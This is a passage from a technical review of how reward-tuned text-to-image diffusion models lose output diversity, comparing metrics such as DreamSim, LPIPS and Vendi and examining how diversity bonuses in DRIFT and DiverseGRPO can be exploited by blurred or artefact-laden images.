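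Because CLIP was trained on images paired with captions, the PickScore model may have lost more variety in what captions mention, such as style and setting, while the HPSv2 model may have lost more in visual details that captions leave out. A team could test this hypothesis by measuring style with CSD, palette with colour histograms and pose with keypoints, all on the same images.

Among Kang and colleagues' SDXL models, DRaFT and SQDF had similar LPIPS scores (0.49 and 0.51), but their DreamSim scores were further apart (0.48 and 0.57). DRaFT's images may have had more similar subjects or colours than SQDF's while still differing from each other at matching positions. But DRaFT also tends to create abstract textures, which can keep LPIPS high even when the pictures look alike. Comparing the percentage falls in the two scores doesn't show which explanation is right, because LPIPS usually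 varies over a narrower range than DreamSim.

A team can also look for the stage of generation where variety disappears. Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, began images with a tuned face generator and switched to the base model partway through. The tuned model had the greatest effect in the early, noisy steps. If images stay alike even when the base model takes over early, the tuned model has probably narrowed their overall structure, such as composition or pose. If the early switch restores variety, the loss happens later and more likely affects details.

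The same study shows where a tuned model's images can end up. From the same seeds, Barceló and colleagues generated 1,000 faces with each model and plotted their CLIP embeddings in two dimensions. Tuning had raised the average aesthetic score from 5.11 to 5.58, and the tuned model's faces clustered around the base model's highest-scoring face. A two-dimensional plot distorts distances, so the cluster is not a measurement of diversity. But its position fits the expected effect of a reward that scores each image separately. (The generator takes no text prompt, so the comparison resembles a test on a single fixed prompt.)

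### Diversity scores as training targets

Some tuning methods reward diversity directly. In DRIFT, each image gets a bonus equal to its average squared DreamSim distance from the other images in its group, which are generated from the same prompt. DiverseGRPO uses DreamSim distances to sort the images for a prompt into clusters. An image's bonus is √(N/n) multiplied by a fixed weight, where N is the number of images for the prompt and n is the number in its cluster. With 20 images, the bonus before weighting is 1.12 for an image in a cluster of 16 and 4.47 for an image alone in its cluster.

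Both formulas can reward a blurred or malformed image as much as a new composition. When Harrington and colleagues adjusted starting noise to raise DreamSim, some images became blurred. Liu, Li and colleagues warn that noisy, low-quality images can receive exaggerated bonuses, so they cap the bonus at 1. DRIFT and DiverseGRPO also keep the ordinary reward, which should discourage obvious faults. But if the reward model doesn't penalise an artefact, the generator can use it to get the diversity bonus without lowering the ordinary reward.

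A score is weaker evidence of diversity when a model has been trained to raise it, because training favours any change that raises the score, including changes that exploit weaknesses in its embedding. Images with high DreamSim distances usually differ in ways people notice, but this may no longer hold after a model is trained to increase those distances.

Liu, Li and colleagues tested the three components of DRIFT separately on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with PickScore as the reward. The table gives each component's reported improvement in diversity.

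| Component | DreamSim | CLIP | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for DreamSim distance | +50% | +29% | +22% |
| Training on a group of similar images chosen from a larger pool | +24% | +29% | +8% |
| Noise in the prompt's embedding during training | +9% | +15% | +3% |

The bonus is the only component that raised DreamSim more than CLIP, which suggests that part of the gain is specific to DreamSim, the score the bonus targets. It also raised the other two scores, so it probably increased real variety too, but the DreamSim figure may overstate the improvement.

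A reward-tuned model can score higher on diversity without keeping noticeably more of what the base model could produce. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, DRIFT had a DreamSim score of 0.570, 36% above Nabla-GFlowNet's 0.419. But their recall, computed here with the base model's images in place of real ones, was almost identical, at 0.297 and 0.296. DRIFT's images were further apart but covered about the same share of the base model's range. Some of the added variety may still be new and useful.

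An evaluation score should be as independent of the training target as possible. CLIP distance is therefore only a partial check on DreamSim. The problem is greater for Liu, Huang and colleagues, whose only direct measure of within-prompt diversity is DreamSim, the distance that also determines the training bonus. Their other diversity measures, including FID, compare the tuned model's images with the base model's. DiverseGRPO's training partly targets those measures too, because it penalises departures from the base model in the early steps.

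*Beyond the Dirac Delta* helps show whether DiverseGRPO's gains extend beyond its target. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, DiverseGRPO scored 17% higher than GRPO on both DreamSim and CLIP, and 18% higher on the pooled Vendi score. Because the three measures agree, the gain is probably not specific to DreamSim. With HPSv2, DiverseGRPO scored 5% higher on DreamSim and 4% higher on CLIP but 7% lower on Vendi, so the benefit is less certain.

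A better evaluation of a model trained with a DreamSim bonus would combine a DINOv2-based Vendi score for each prompt with direct measures of the attributes that matter. LPIPS could help check composition, if someone also looks for noise and artefacts. Human raters could judge whether the images differ in useful ways. The team should choose these measures before training and leave at least one unused until the end. If the team uses a score to select a checkpoint or set the size of the diversity bonus, that score also becomes a target, even though the training algorithm never uses it.
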